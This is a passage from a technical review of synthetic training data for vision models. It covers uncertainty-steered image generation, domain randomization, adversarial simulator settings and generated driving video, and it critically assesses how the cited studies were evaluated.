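For comparison, the best earlier method that used neither generated images nor CLIP scored 57.2% overall and 42.2% on the rare classes.

Entropy probably works better than loss because loss is also high when the picture clearly shows something other than its label. For example, if a classifier confidently identifies a plant in a picture labeled "sorrel", meaning the horse, the loss is high but the entropy is low.

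Choosing images by FID, a standard quality measure where lower is better, would have favored the wrong ones. Entropy steering produced the most useful images but the worst FID, 21.4, compared with 13.6 without steering. Steering by the hardness score produced the best FID, 10.8, but the lowest overall accuracy. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) similarly found that a lower FID did not always go with better results.

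When the classifier started from CLIP, which was already trained on a very large outside collection, the entropy-steered images raised accuracy on rare classes from 59.3% to 64.3% and lowered it on common classes from 84.5% to 83.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 77%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the rare classes occur in the target environment and how serious mistakes on them are.

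Another test was closer to the problem of the cyclist in rain at dusk. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of animal and object in six conditions, such as dim light or water, and some combinations of subject and condition have no training photographs. In the worst combination, a model with ordinary training classified 35.0% of test photographs correctly. Adding 229,000 images generated without steering lowered this to 32.7%, while adding entropy-steered images raised it to 49.2%. The best method without generated images reached 43.3%. Average accuracy was about 85% with or without the steered images, so it does not reflect this improvement. Each combination has only about 50 test photographs on average, so the exact figures for the worst one are uncertain.

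### Other ways to decide what to generate

Uncertainty is only a proxy for usefulness, and other methods start from real examples that are difficult for the classifier. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* generates new versions of only the examples that the network learns slowly. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, doing this for about 30% of the dataset worked best, whereas earlier methods typically generated 10 to 30 times as many images as the dataset contained. The new versions also gave steadier updates and a lower training loss than repeating the same real images. In a related method, *GenDataAgent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate images during fine-tuning. They favour images that complement difficult real examples, in particular those whose gradients vary a lot. Both methods tie the new images to real ones, which should make them less likely to drift from the target environment.

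One could also try to learn directly which generated images are useful. A second, smaller network can be trained to weight each training image so that the classifier does better on real validation images. An image gains weight if training on it lowers the validation loss by more than the weighted average for its batch. Du, Zhao and Li (2026) explain in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* why this often does no better than weighting every image equally. As the best images gain weight, they raise the average, so fewer images exceed it and a few dominate the batch.

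In Du and colleagues' experiments, a single image in a batch of 64 or 256 took between 5% and 25% of the total weight. If one image in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight and the rest share the remainder equally, the batch is only about as informative as 14 equally weighted images, and the updates to the weighting network become very noisy. Du and colleagues used larger batches and gave the network better information, such as where each image lies relative to the training and validation data. Either change alone helped little or not at all, but together they improved results by an average of 5.5% over weighting all images equally.

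### Hard examples in feature space

Hard examples can also be sets of features rather than images. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled images by giving two altered versions of the same image similar features and giving different images different ones. The other images are called negatives, and a negative is hard if its features are already close to those of the image it is compared with. *Fake & Square* (Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues, 2025) created extra hard negatives by combining and altering the features of real ones, which takes far less computation than generating an image. It also tested adding 130,000 generated images to the roughly 130,000 real ones in ImageNet-100.

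The DeiT-S network reached 79.4% accuracy without the extra negatives or the generated images and 82.1% with both, but the version with both trained for twice as many updates. With equal numbers of updates, accuracy was 79.0% with the extra negatives, 79.0% with the generated images and 78.1% with both, so some or all of the gain may come from longer training. The Swin-T network did best with the extra negatives alone, rising only from 83.9% to 84.0%.

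### Most of the gain comes in the first round

Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, apply steering to classifiers that decide whether an image is AI-generated. These often fail on images from generators that were not in their training data. Instead of guiding each picture separately, the team adjusts a small set of extra parameters inside the generator to minimise

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\text{fake}}(x)\big)+\lambda\,\|\gamma(x)-\gamma(x_0)\|^2.$$

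The first term is small when the classifier classifies the generated image $x$ as real. The second term keeps $x$ close to a realistic picture, $x_0$, which the unadjusted generator would have made from the same prompt and noise. The function $\gamma$ extracts features from both images. The task also avoids wrong labels, since every image the generator makes is AI-generated by definition.

Cao and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on seven benchmarks that included images from many other generators. One round of generating hard images and retraining raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on real and generated images, by 14.6 percentage points. A second round added 1.3 points and a third added 0.7. They think the first round covers most of the important weaknesses and later rounds mostly find similar images again.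 Because each round uses a lot of resources, they recommend only one.

Deliberate Practice shows nearly the same pattern on ImageNet. Accuracy was 42.5% with 654,000 unsteered images, 50.2% after one steered round of the same size and 50.7% after two. Another 17 rounds raised it only to 51.2%. Doubling the number of unsteered images would have added 1.6 points, so most of the 7.7-point gain in the first round came from the steering.

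Accuracy keeps improving for more rounds when each round adds fewer images. On ImageNet-100, starting from 32,000 images and adding 16,000 per round, accuracy rose from 59.5% after three rounds to 64.4% after eight, about one point per round. The training set then held 160,000 images. With a starting set of 130,000 and rounds of 64,000, going from 27 rounds to 47 added about 1.3 million images but raised accuracy by 0.4 points, from 68.5% to 68.9%.

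## Experiments: rendered scenes with random or adversarial settings

A text-to-image generator may draw a plant when the label means a horse. A graphics simulator avoids such mistakes because it takes the label from the stored scene. Besides bounding boxes, it can supply exact object outlines and the distance of every pixel from the camera. The user can also change one thing at a time, such as the height of the sun or the street behind a car, while the car stays in the same spot.

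*Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two gaps between rendered images and photographs. The appearance gap covers things like textures, lighting and sensor noise, while the content gap covers which objects are in the scene and where they are. For example, a simulation of Karlsruhe has too little traffic and too few tall buildings to train a detector for Tokyo, however realistic each car looks.

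### Making reality one more variation

One remedy is to make the simulator more realistic, but that takes artists a lot of time. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) instead varies everything in the simulator that is irrelevant to the task, so widely that, to the model, a real photograph is one more variation. If the table has a new colour in every image, for example, the model can't rely on the table's colour.

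The team trained networks to locate each of eight simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. The training images looked nothing like a real room. For each one, the simulator gave every surface a random plain colour, gradient or checkerboard, added up to ten other objects, changed the lights and moved the camera by a few centimetres.

The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on rendered ones. The team used no real images of the task for training. Most of the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, but with enough rendered images, networks trained from scratch did nearly as well. Using two of the detectors, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

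With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Leaving the other objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but leaving out the random image noise made almost no difference. The content gap was small from the start because the simulator used a fixed table height and roughly the real camera position.

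### Random cars on real streets

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues tried the method on KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car driving around Karlsruhe. They rendered 100,000 images, each with up to 14 cars floating at random angles in front of a random photograph, with random textures and with cones, spheres and other shapes among the cars. For comparison, they used Virtual KITTI, about 2,500 rendered images that imitate KITTI's streets. The table shows average precision, from 0 to 100, on 500 real KITTI images.

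| Detector | Trained on random scenes | Trained on Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

Two of the three detectors did better with the random scenes, although these look far less like KITTI. All of these scores are probably a little too high, because the team stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off. They also counted only fairly large cars in plain view.

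The detectors trained on random scenes had more false alarms when set to find nearly all the cars. Tremblay and colleagues suspect this is because their scenes lack context, such as rows of parked cars. *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018) added context to the random settings, and its images gave better results on KITTI than other synthetic datasets or real photographs from elsewhere.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 real KITTI images raised the score of the Faster R-CNN detector trained on rendered images to 98.5, about 2 points more than training on the real images alone. In this test, the rendered images supplemented a large real dataset rather than replacing it. Adding more rendered images would probably not have helped, since the benefit levelled off at about 10,000 for a pre-trained network in a separate test.

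### An adversary that chooses the scenes

Many random scenes are easy for the model and teach it little. *Adversarial Domain Randomization* (2018) therefore uses a policy, a probability distribution over simulator settings that learns to favour scenes the model handles badly. Let $s$ be the settings, $x_s$ and $y_s$ the rendered image and its label, $f_\theta$ the model and $\pi$ the policy. Training then aims at

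$$\min_\theta\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[L(f_\theta(x_s),y_s)\big].$$

Ordinary domain randomisation has the same loss but keeps $\pi$ uniform.

The main test was car detection in footage from two surveillance cameras, part of a collection called VIRAT. The team rebuilt both scenes in a simulator, with the real geometry and camera position, and divided the ground into cells. Training goes roughly like this:

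1. The policy picks a cell and puts a car, a person or a distracting shape there, and repeats this until the scene has between 2 and 12 objects.
2. The simulator chooses the size, pose, texture and exact position of each object at random and renders the scene.
3. The detector predicts boxes, and the program measures how much they overlap the true ones.
4. The policy raises the probability of cells where the overlap was poor.
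5. The detector trains on the new images, and the next round begins.

The reward for a cell is minus the overlap between the detector's box and the car's true box, so worse detections give higher rewards. If a car cut off by the edge of the picture has an overlap of 0.3, the reward is −0.3, while a car in plain view with an overlap of 0.9 gives −0.9. The policy therefore shifts towards the edges. The table shows average precision on real footage.

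| Training images | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs only | 92.9 | 85.5 |
| 5,000 random | 96.5 | 88.1 |
| 5,000 adversarial | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| 10,000 random | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| 10,000 adversarial | 98.2 | 96.4 |

With 5,000 images, the adversary helped a lot on scene 2, which has many cut-off cars. With 10,000, random settings were better on both scenes, so the claim that the method needs fewer images is only partly right. The adversary gave about 70% of the improvement from doubling the number of random images on scene 2, and a little under half on scene 1.

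Sorscher and colleagues found the reverse, that hard examples are best when data is plentiful. The team explains its own result by arguing that 10,000 random images, with about ten objects each, already contain enough of everything in the target environment. The adversary's images then add no new rare cases, but still show cars in the wrong places too often.

In a second test, the model classified real photographs into 12 classes, and the adversary raised its average accuracy from 25.5% to 27.1%. The adversary concentrated on classes that the model confused, such as cars and buses. Accuracy on trucks rose from 3% to 10%, but accuracy on trains, which the adversary showed less often, fell from 55% to 48%. Domain adaptation, which also uses unlabelled real images, raised average accuracy far more, to 47.6% with random settings and 50.5% with the adversary.

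### Choosing settings by their results

A scene can be hard without being useful. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning To Simulate*, reward the policy for what the model learns instead. The policy proposes settings, such as the probability of cars on each stretch of road or the mix of weather. The simulator renders a small dataset with them, a model trains on it, and the reward is that model's accuracy on labelled real validation images. In symbols, the policy maximises

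$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(s))\big],$$

where $\theta^*(s)$ are the model's parameters after training with settings $s$, and $A_{\text{val}}$ is validation accuracy. Nobody can differentiate through the renderer, so the policy learns by trial and error, making settings more likely if they score above the recent average.

On KITTI, the task was to mark the pixels that belong to cars. The overlap with the true regions was 0.480 with random settings and 0.579 with learned ones, but a network trained on 982 real images reached 0.778. The method also needs labelled real images for the reward, and *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) warns that rewards calculated on the target can lead to overfitting.

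In an experiment where the test images were also rendered, training with the learned settings worked better than training with the settings used to produce the validation images. So imitating the target exactly isn't always the best way to train for it, which is the main argument for looking for hard or unusual scenes.

Kar and colleagues' method, Meta-Sim, uses mostly unlabelled photographs. A scene grammar, a set of random rules, first lays out a road with cars, houses and trees. A neural network then moves and turns the objects until the features of the rendered images resemble those of unlabelled KITTI photographs. Meta-Sim uses labelled photographs only in the last stage, where a detector's accuracy on 100 of them serves as a reward.

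For cars of moderate difficulty, average precision rose from 63.7 with the plain grammar to 66.3, and the last stage did not raise it further. Using another network to make the rendered images look like photographs had a larger effect. It raised the score to about 75 with or without Meta-Sim's adjustments, although the adjustments still helped on easy and hard cars.

A detector trained only on the 100 labelled photographs scored 62.0, slightly less than one trained only on scenes from the plain grammar. Training on the grammar's scenes first and then on the photographs gave 72.7, and using Meta-Sim's scenes instead gave 73.9. With so few real images, pretraining on rendered scenes added over 10 points, and choosing better settings for those scenes added about one more.

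*Task2Sim* (2021) trained a model to predict good simulator settings from a numerical description of the task, again using task accuracy as the reward.

### Scenes that never occur

If nothing limits the policy, the worst distribution in the adversarial formula puts all its probability on the scene with the highest loss. That scene may contain a car hidden entirely behind a wall. The car's label is exact, but the image shows no sign of the car, so a detector can only learn to guess.

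The adversary showed a mild form of this when the task was estimating distances. It learned to put people and cars far from the camera, where they covered few pixels. The team reports that the model became good at small objects, but an adversary with more freedom could have made them too small to see. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* notes that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations where the learner can't succeed. Limiting the adversary's power gives developers another sensitive setting to tune.

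The simplest limit is a fixed range for each setting. *Active Domain Randomization* starts with a range around each default setting, and the VIRAT adversary could choose only the kind and rough position of each object. A scene grammar adds rules about how objects relate, such as requiring cars to drive in lanes. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) gradually widened the ranges while training both its vision model and its control policy. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026), a method for training robots, rejects scenes that violate the simulator's constraints and favours settings with a high estimated benefit in the real world.

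Rules can have loopholes, though. Kar and colleagues' network sometimes put two cars in the same place, so that only one was visible. This made a crowded scene look right without moving the extra car out of it. Limits also rule out impossible scenes but still allow improbable ones, such as a street where every car is half out of the picture. Training on too many such streets may be why the adversary did worse than random settings at 10,000 images.

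### How many real images rendered ones replace

To measure how many real images the rendered ones can replace, researchers have to vary the number of real images both with and without the rendered ones. Otherwise, a small drop in accuracy after removing real images may only mean that there were more than enough of them.

Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, varied the two numbers separately. They trained two pre-trained networks on up to 6,000 real and 6,000 rendered pictures of cats and dogs, and on up to 1,200 of each showing good and defective welds. With rendered images in the training set, the networks came close to their best accuracy with 13% to 40% fewer real images. (The paper's summary claims that 10% of the real images are enough, which the detailed results don't support.)

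Even the lower figure is doubtful, because the paper doesn't show how the networks would have done with the smaller real sets alone. When Smutny and Jones kept the real images fixed and added rendered ones, accuracy didn't change consistently. Rendered images alone matched real ones in just one case, the larger network on cats and dogs, and that network had already learned about both animals from ImageNet. On welds, the networks trained only on rendered images scored 61% and 40%. About 70% of the weld images show defects, so always answering "defective" would probably have been more accurate.

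*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) includes the missing comparison. Its real training photographs showed plastic fruit. The table gives mean average precision on similar photographs and on photographs of real fruit against a new background.

| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 97.8 | 74.8 |
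| 100 real | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 1,000 rendered | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 1,000 rendered and 50 real | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 1,000 rendered and 100 real | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| 5,000 rendered and 100 real | 98.4 | 68.0 |

The paper's figures appear to contradict its conclusion that rendered images can substantially reduce the need for labelled photographs. Adding 1,000 rendered images to 50 real ones slightly lowered both scores, so their real-data equivalent was zero or less. Adding them to 100 real images raised the score on real fruit, but it was still no better than with 50 real images alone. The detector had been pre-trained on COCO, which includes apples, bananas and oranges, so it probably had little left to learn from the rendered fruit.

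*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports better results for detecting pallets. Training on rendered images alone was again not enough, but adding them to a tenth of the real images markedly improved performance over that tenth alone, on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Adding them to larger sets of real images also helped.

*Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues, 2026) kept the training set at 10,756 drone images and replaced some of the real ones with rendered ones. Before any replacement, two detectors scored 73.1 and 71.4. Replacing half of the real images lowered both scores by less than 3 points, and replacing 70% lowered them by 3.3 and 7.2 points. With no real images left, the scores fell to 36.5 and 23.0.

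This looks like a saving of about 5,000 real images, but again nobody trained a model on the remaining real images alone. The real images also appear to show only about 1,000 scenes, each in eleven blends of a visible and a thermal picture. A random 30% of the images would still include about 98% of the scenes. So the experiment mostly removed near-duplicates until the last step, when it removed every real scene at once.

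### Vehicles in a new region

Developers often have labelled images from one region but need a detector for another. *Synthetic Data for Object Detection* (Fang, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, addresses this problem for vehicles in aerial photographs, using a diffusion model instead of a renderer. The method comes from *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025).

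One method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on photographs from two regions and then generates new images of one of them, the target region. A diffusion model doesn't record where it has drawn a car, so a detector is trained to predict bounding boxes from the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that are associated with the word "car". The detector learns this on generated images of the other region, where an ordinary detector can supply the boxes, and then labels the images of the target region.

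Average precision was 4% to 23% higher than with training on the first region alone. However, the method needs real photographs of the new region, each labelled for whether it contains a vehicle. These labels take much less work than boxes, so the method reduces labelling work more than it reduces the number of photographs needed.

### Conditions for transfer

The renderer has to reproduce whatever the model uses to recognise the object. In the landmine study, this was often the difference in temperature between mine and soil. The simulator only approximated that difference, using three materials and no sensor noise. When rendered images replaced half of the real ones, one detector gained 1 point on purely visible images and lost 4.1 on purely thermal ones. Li and colleagues also point out that randomising a setting destroys any signal it carries. Colours can be randomised if the model finds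 a cube by its shape, but randomising temperatures would hide the difference between mine and soil.

Fine detail matters for small objects. The rendered mines had a lower resolution than the real ones, and detectors trained only on them scored 51.8 on images taken from 5 metres up but 10.5 on images from 20 metres. With real training images, the score fell less, from 85.7 to 59.7.

Making rendered images look more real can improve performance, as it did on KITTI, but it can also reduce it. Li and colleagues used a network to restyle their rendered images, which brought their colours and edges much closer to those of real images. Replacing half of the real images with the restyled ones lowered the score by over 17%, probably in part because the network had been trained on an older set of renderings and left a greenish tint on the mines.

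The simulated content also has to match the real environment, which is easier for one table or one surveillance camera than for a whole city. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually build a simulator close to the real environment and calibrate it before randomising anything. The theoretical coverage requirement applies here too, since random colours can't make up for a vehicle type missing from the simulator.

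Rendered images help most when real ones are few and the detector still makes many mistakes, as with the 100 KITTI photographs, though the effect still depends on the model. When Li and colleagues added all their synthetic images to the full real set, one detector's score rose from 71.4 to 76.3 and the other's fell from 73.1 to 69.8. Developers therefore need enough labelled real images to test the model they intend to use.

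## Experiments: hard driving scenes from learned video generators

Several groups have trained video generators on recordings from cars instead of building 3D streets for a simulator. The generated video looks much more like camera footage than simulator output does, and a developer can re-create a recorded junction in snow or with an added bus. But the labels are no longer exact, because the video may not precisely match what the developer specified.

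### From boxes and maps to labelled video

*HelloWorld* (2026) describes such a generator, a diffusion model with 2 billion parameters that produces video for seven cameras at once. The model first trains on single-camera video, partly from cars and partly from general collections, and learns how a scene changes as the camera moves. It then trains on synchronised recordings from all seven cameras, with extra connections between neighbouring views that help ensure a truck leaving one view appears in the next. Finally, it learns to follow a road map and a 3D box for every object.

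The boxes make the video useful for training a detector because they double as labels. The developer specifies a box for a cyclist, and the generator draws a cyclist there. The car's path is a separate input, so the developer can also move the camera across the barrier into the oncoming lane of a recorded street. With a text description, the developer can set the weather and light or request something unusual, such as an accident.

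The generator makes a long video in short chunks, each continuing from the one before. Small errors can build up, so the team trained it partly on its own imperfect output. Neighbouring camera views still don't quite agree. The team matched points between views and measured how far they were from the positions predicted by the cameras' geometry. The error was 1.7 pixels for real video, 4.2 for generated video and 3.5 for video from a faster version of the generator. The faster version takes 143 seconds on eight GPUs to generate 61 frames from all seven cameras. These experiments measure how realistic and controllable the videos are, but not whether training on them improves a detector.

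### Gains that came from longer training

Most of these tests use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras. The standard split has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. A detector must place a 3D box around each object, and its main score is mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. A second score, NDS, also counts errors in properties such as position, direction and speed.

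In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in earlier tests. Researchers had usually compared a detector trained on generated video and then on real recordings with one trained on the real recordings alone, so the first detector had trained for twice as many epochs, or passes through the data.

Longer training explained the whole gain reported for two earlier video generators, Panacea and SubjectDrive. With the standard number of epochs, real data alone gave an mAP of 34.5. Detectors that also used video from Panacea and SubjectDrive scored 37.1 and 38.1, respectively. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the epochs on real data alone, the score rose to 38.4.

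### Inserting objects into recorded scenes

Zeng and colleagues then tested their own method, Dream4Drive, against detectors with equally long training. It adds objects to real recordings:

1. Cut an object, such as a bus, out of a photograph. An image generator draws it from other angles, and another network turns these views into a 3D model.
2. Choose a path for the object through a recorded scene, and render it from each camera in every frame.
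3. Extract the depth, surface directions and edges of the recorded background.
4. Give all of this to a video generator, which produces the finished scene, including the object's shadow and reflections.

The developer chose where the object goes, so its 3D box is known in advance. The team inserted one object from each of ten classes into each of seven scenes and took six frames from each video. This gave 420 samples, equal to 1.5% of the 28,130 real training samples. Making them took less than three hours of computing and about five minutes of human work, not counting fine-tuning the generator.

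The table shows mAP on larger images than the previous test used. "Pasted objects" are the rendered 3D models placed directly in the recording, without the video generator.

| Training length | Real data | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

With standard training, adding 420 samples raised the score by 4.6 points, a surprising amount for 70 inserted objects. All ten classes gained between 2.4 and 5.7 points. But training twice as long on real data alone added 6.1 points, so the detector was far from fully trained at the standard length. With longer training, the samples added 1.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the new objects contributed. With smaller images and double training, the gain was only 0.3 points.

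After triple training, big vehicles gained the most, with buses up 4.1 points, trailers 3.6 and construction vehicles 3.2. Bicycles lost 1.5 points and barriers 1.1. Two other random sets of seven scenes gave overall scores within 0.2 points of the original, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of scenes.

With standard training, pasted objects brought 4.0 of the 4.6 points, so the video generator itself added little. With triple training, pasted objects no longer raised mAP, though they still raised NDS by 0.6 points. Realistic shadows and reflections may matter more once the detector has learned the basics.

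Inserting objects into 35 scenes instead of seven lowered the detector's score after double training from 43.6 to 42.3, about the same as with real data alone. The team suspects that too many unusual scenes outweigh the ordinary ones. Adding versions of the original 420 samples restyled as rain or night, however, raised the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

Generated video still differs clearly from real video. Zeng and colleagues used their generator to recreate the whole nuScenes validation set and tested a detector trained on real data. The detector's mAP was 24.4 on the recreated scenes and 36.1 on the real ones. Some of the drop must come from objects that the generator drew badly or slightly out of place. If a detector were trained on these scenes, the labels for those objects would be wrong.

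### Aiming at the detector's failures

Dream4Drive's scenes are unusual, but the method doesn't check whether the detector finds them difficult. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, choose what to generate from the detector's own mistakes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Each round goes as follows:

1. Test the current detector on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes and pick the 75 with the lowest scores. For each, list up to four classes on which the detector does much worse than usual.
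2. For each of the 75 scenes, find 16 similar clips in the training set.
3. Show pictures of the difficult scene and the list of weak classes to an AI agent, a GPT-6 model. The agent edits the first frame of each training clip by inserting objects or changing the weather.
4. Turn each edited frame into a six-camera video.
5. Train the detector on the real data and all the synthetic data so far, and start again.

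Each round thus involves 1,200 clips. To find similar ones, the program compares two scenes $x$ and $y$ by

$$0.7\cos\big(\ell(x),\ell(y)\big)+0.3\cos\big(r(x),r(y)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a list of numbers describing the spatial layout, $r$ describes how the car moves, and the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. A missed motorcycle at a left turn therefore leads the agent to clips of left turns at similar junctions. The scenes don't have to look alike, since the agent can change the weather.

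Inserting an object takes several steps because an image generator rarely draws things exactly where intended. A vision-language model first suggests a spot on the road, and a geometry program computes a 3D box for the object there. An image-editing model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, draws the object. Another vision-language model then finds the object in the edited picture, and the program fits a new 3D box to the object as drawn. If the picture has hardly changed inside the box, the program rejects the edit.

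The agent sees the result and can try again. In the first round, it retried 431 of 520 failed insertions, usually on a different side of the car. When the agent instead had to plan all its edits in advance, the program accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions that had not changed the picture. Training on these would teach the detector to see objects on empty road.

The agent also keeps notes between rounds on which edits worked and which seemed to help the detector. For example, it learned to stop after inserting one bus when there was no room for a second. By the third round, 87% of its insertions succeeded, compared with 66% without the notes. Only the detector and the notes improve, since the agent itself doesn't change.

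The table shows the results on the validation scenes. "Replay" means regenerating the whole training set with its original boxes and maps.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| Real and replay | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| Real and targeted, one round | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| Real and targeted, three rounds | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

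One round of targeted scenes gained about twice as much as replay, using less than a fifth as many synthetic frames. The first round added 4.35 points, but the next two together added 1.81, or 0.93 without the agent's notes. Cao and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in their detectors of AI-generated images.

Motorcycles, construction vehicles and bicycles have the fewest labelled boxes in the training set. Replay hardly helped the detector find the first two and made it worse at finding bicycles, while targeted scenes improved detection of all three. Replay repeats the original mix of objects, so it can't fix a shortage of bicycles.

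### Possible explanations for the gain

The most serious problem with these results is that Yao and colleagues used the same validation scenes to choose the targets and to measure the improvement. They did not edit any validation scene, but the agent saw pictures from the scenes where the detector did worst, picked training clips with the same layout, and added the objects that the detector had missed in those scenes. Its notes also drew on validation scores. The synthetic data was therefore fitted to the validation scenes, unlike the replay data. The 150 nuScenes test scenes were not used in this process, so a result on them would show how much of the gain holds on other scenes.

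Using known failures is reasonable in practice. A developer with labelled footage from a new city would want to target the detector's mistakes there, as long as other footage from that city was available for testing. But this requires extra labelled data, and a detector might gain a good deal from training on that data directly. The 150 validation scenes would enlarge the training set of 700 by about a fifth.

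The targeted scenes, unlike the replay data, also benefit from two outside models, GPT-6 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, which learned what motorcycles and rain look like from enormous collections of other data. The comparison between replay and targeted scenes therefore combines at least three changes: the choice of scenes, the newly inserted objects and the use of outside models trained on other data.

A comparison with randomly chosen scenes, edited by the same agent and models, could have separated these effects. Yao and colleagues ran one in the third round but reported only the edits. With random scenes and no list of weak classes, the agent inserted objects in 34% of clips, and the clips that kept their insertions gained an average of 6.8 new boxes. With targeting, the figures were 97% and 9.3. If similar shares of the edits passed the checks, targeting produced about four times as many new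 labelled objects per clip. Without detection scores for the random scenes, we can't tell whether the detector improved simply because it saw many more bicycles and motorcycles, wherever they were.

Training time is another uncertainty. All the detectors trained for 24 epochs, but on datasets of different sizes. If each epoch covered all the frames, the detector with replay made nearly twice as many updates as the one with real data alone, which could account for its entire gain. The detector with three rounds of targeted scenes made about one and a half times as many updates as the real-only detector. By training for longer, Zeng and colleagues reached 43.1 with the same type of detector, smaller images and only real data. Other settings may have differed, but their result suggests that the real-only score of 39.82 could have been higher.

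Targeted scenes beat replay with fewer frames, so longer training is less likely to explain the difference, but only if each round's detector started afresh. In the paper's formula, each round updates the previous detector. If this means continuing from its parameters, the final detector had trained for several times as long.

It also helps to compare the gain with a simpler change. Raising the resolution of the detector's input from 448 × 256 to 1024 × 576 pixels increased the real-only score from 31.27 to 39.82. That is 8.55 points, more than the 6.16 points from all three rounds of targeted scenes. (A detector with larger images does need more computing power in the car.)

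### Adding generated clips and replacing real ones

Dream4Drive and DriveDreamer-RSI both kept all the real training data, so they don't show how much real data generated scenes could replace. *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested both adding generated scenes to the real data and replacing real data with them. Its network takes dashcam video and estimates, frame by frame, how likely an accident is.

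The team generated only videos of normal driving, because they didn't think anyone understood the visual signs of an accident well enough to generate accident videos. They took real road layouts from OpenStreetMap, filled them with simulated traffic, and used a generator trained on nuScenes to turn the result into video. A vision-language model estimated how often rain, darkness and other conditions occurred in the real dataset, and the generated videos kept the same proportions.

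| Training videos | Number | Average precision | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1,280 | 86.3% | 3.58 s |
| Real, plus 320 generated | 1,600 | 92.1% | 3.71 s |
| 320 real ones replaced by generated ones | 1,280 | 84.2% | 3.30 s |

Adding 320 generated videos improved both scores, while replacing 320 real videos with them made both worse. A generated video of normal driving therefore helped less than a real one. The generated replacements may still have helped, but we can't tell because nobody trained a network on the remaining 960 real videos alone. Several studies of rendered images lack the same comparison.

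The value may be lower partly because every generated video showed normal driving. The network could get these right by recognising the generator's blurry lane lines and slightly deformed cars, without learning anything about traffic. On a larger dataset, adding 300 generated videos raised average precision by 1.0 to 3.3 points for all four networks tested, so the benefit doesn't seem limited to one network design.

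### Hard scenes for models that drive

Some recent systems plan a car's path directly from camera images. For these, a hard scene is one where the car has to react, for example when another vehicle cuts in. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generates such scenes from nuScenes recordings. A network converts each recording into a 3D scene made of small coloured blobs called Gaussians and marks which parts are road. The program then adds a vehicle and searches for a path that puts it on a collision course with the recorded car.

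A collision that nobody could avoid would teach the model nothing useful, much like a car hidden behind a wall in a rendered scene. The search therefore gives each path a score that includes the term

$$(1-c)(1+d)+\gamma\,c\,(1-f),$$

and lower scores are better. Here $c$ is 1 if the recorded car would be hit and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1, and $f$ is 1 if the car could still escape by braking, accelerating or swerving. A near miss costs between 1 and 2, an unavoidable collision costs $\gamma$, and an avoidable one costs nothing. The escape must also avoid the rest of the traffic and stay on the road. With this check in the search, only 1% of collision courses had no escape that the program could find, compared with 15% when it considered only the added vehicle.

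The recorded path now leads to a crash, so the program picks a safe path for the next three seconds from a set of candidates and uses that as the label instead. After rendering, another network adjusts the added vehicle's lighting and colours to match its surroundings. The whole process takes 112 seconds per usable scene on one graphics card, compared with more than 20 minutes for two earlier methods that generate the video with diffusion models.

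Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three published driving models, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, with different shares of samples from an adversarial version of the training set. All runs used the same number of samples, and the 0% version consisted of the original scenes rendered in the same way. The detector experiments often lacked these controls, which make the comparison fairer. The 100% version still included 151 unchanged scenes, because the program found a suitable collision course in only 549 of the 700 training scenes.

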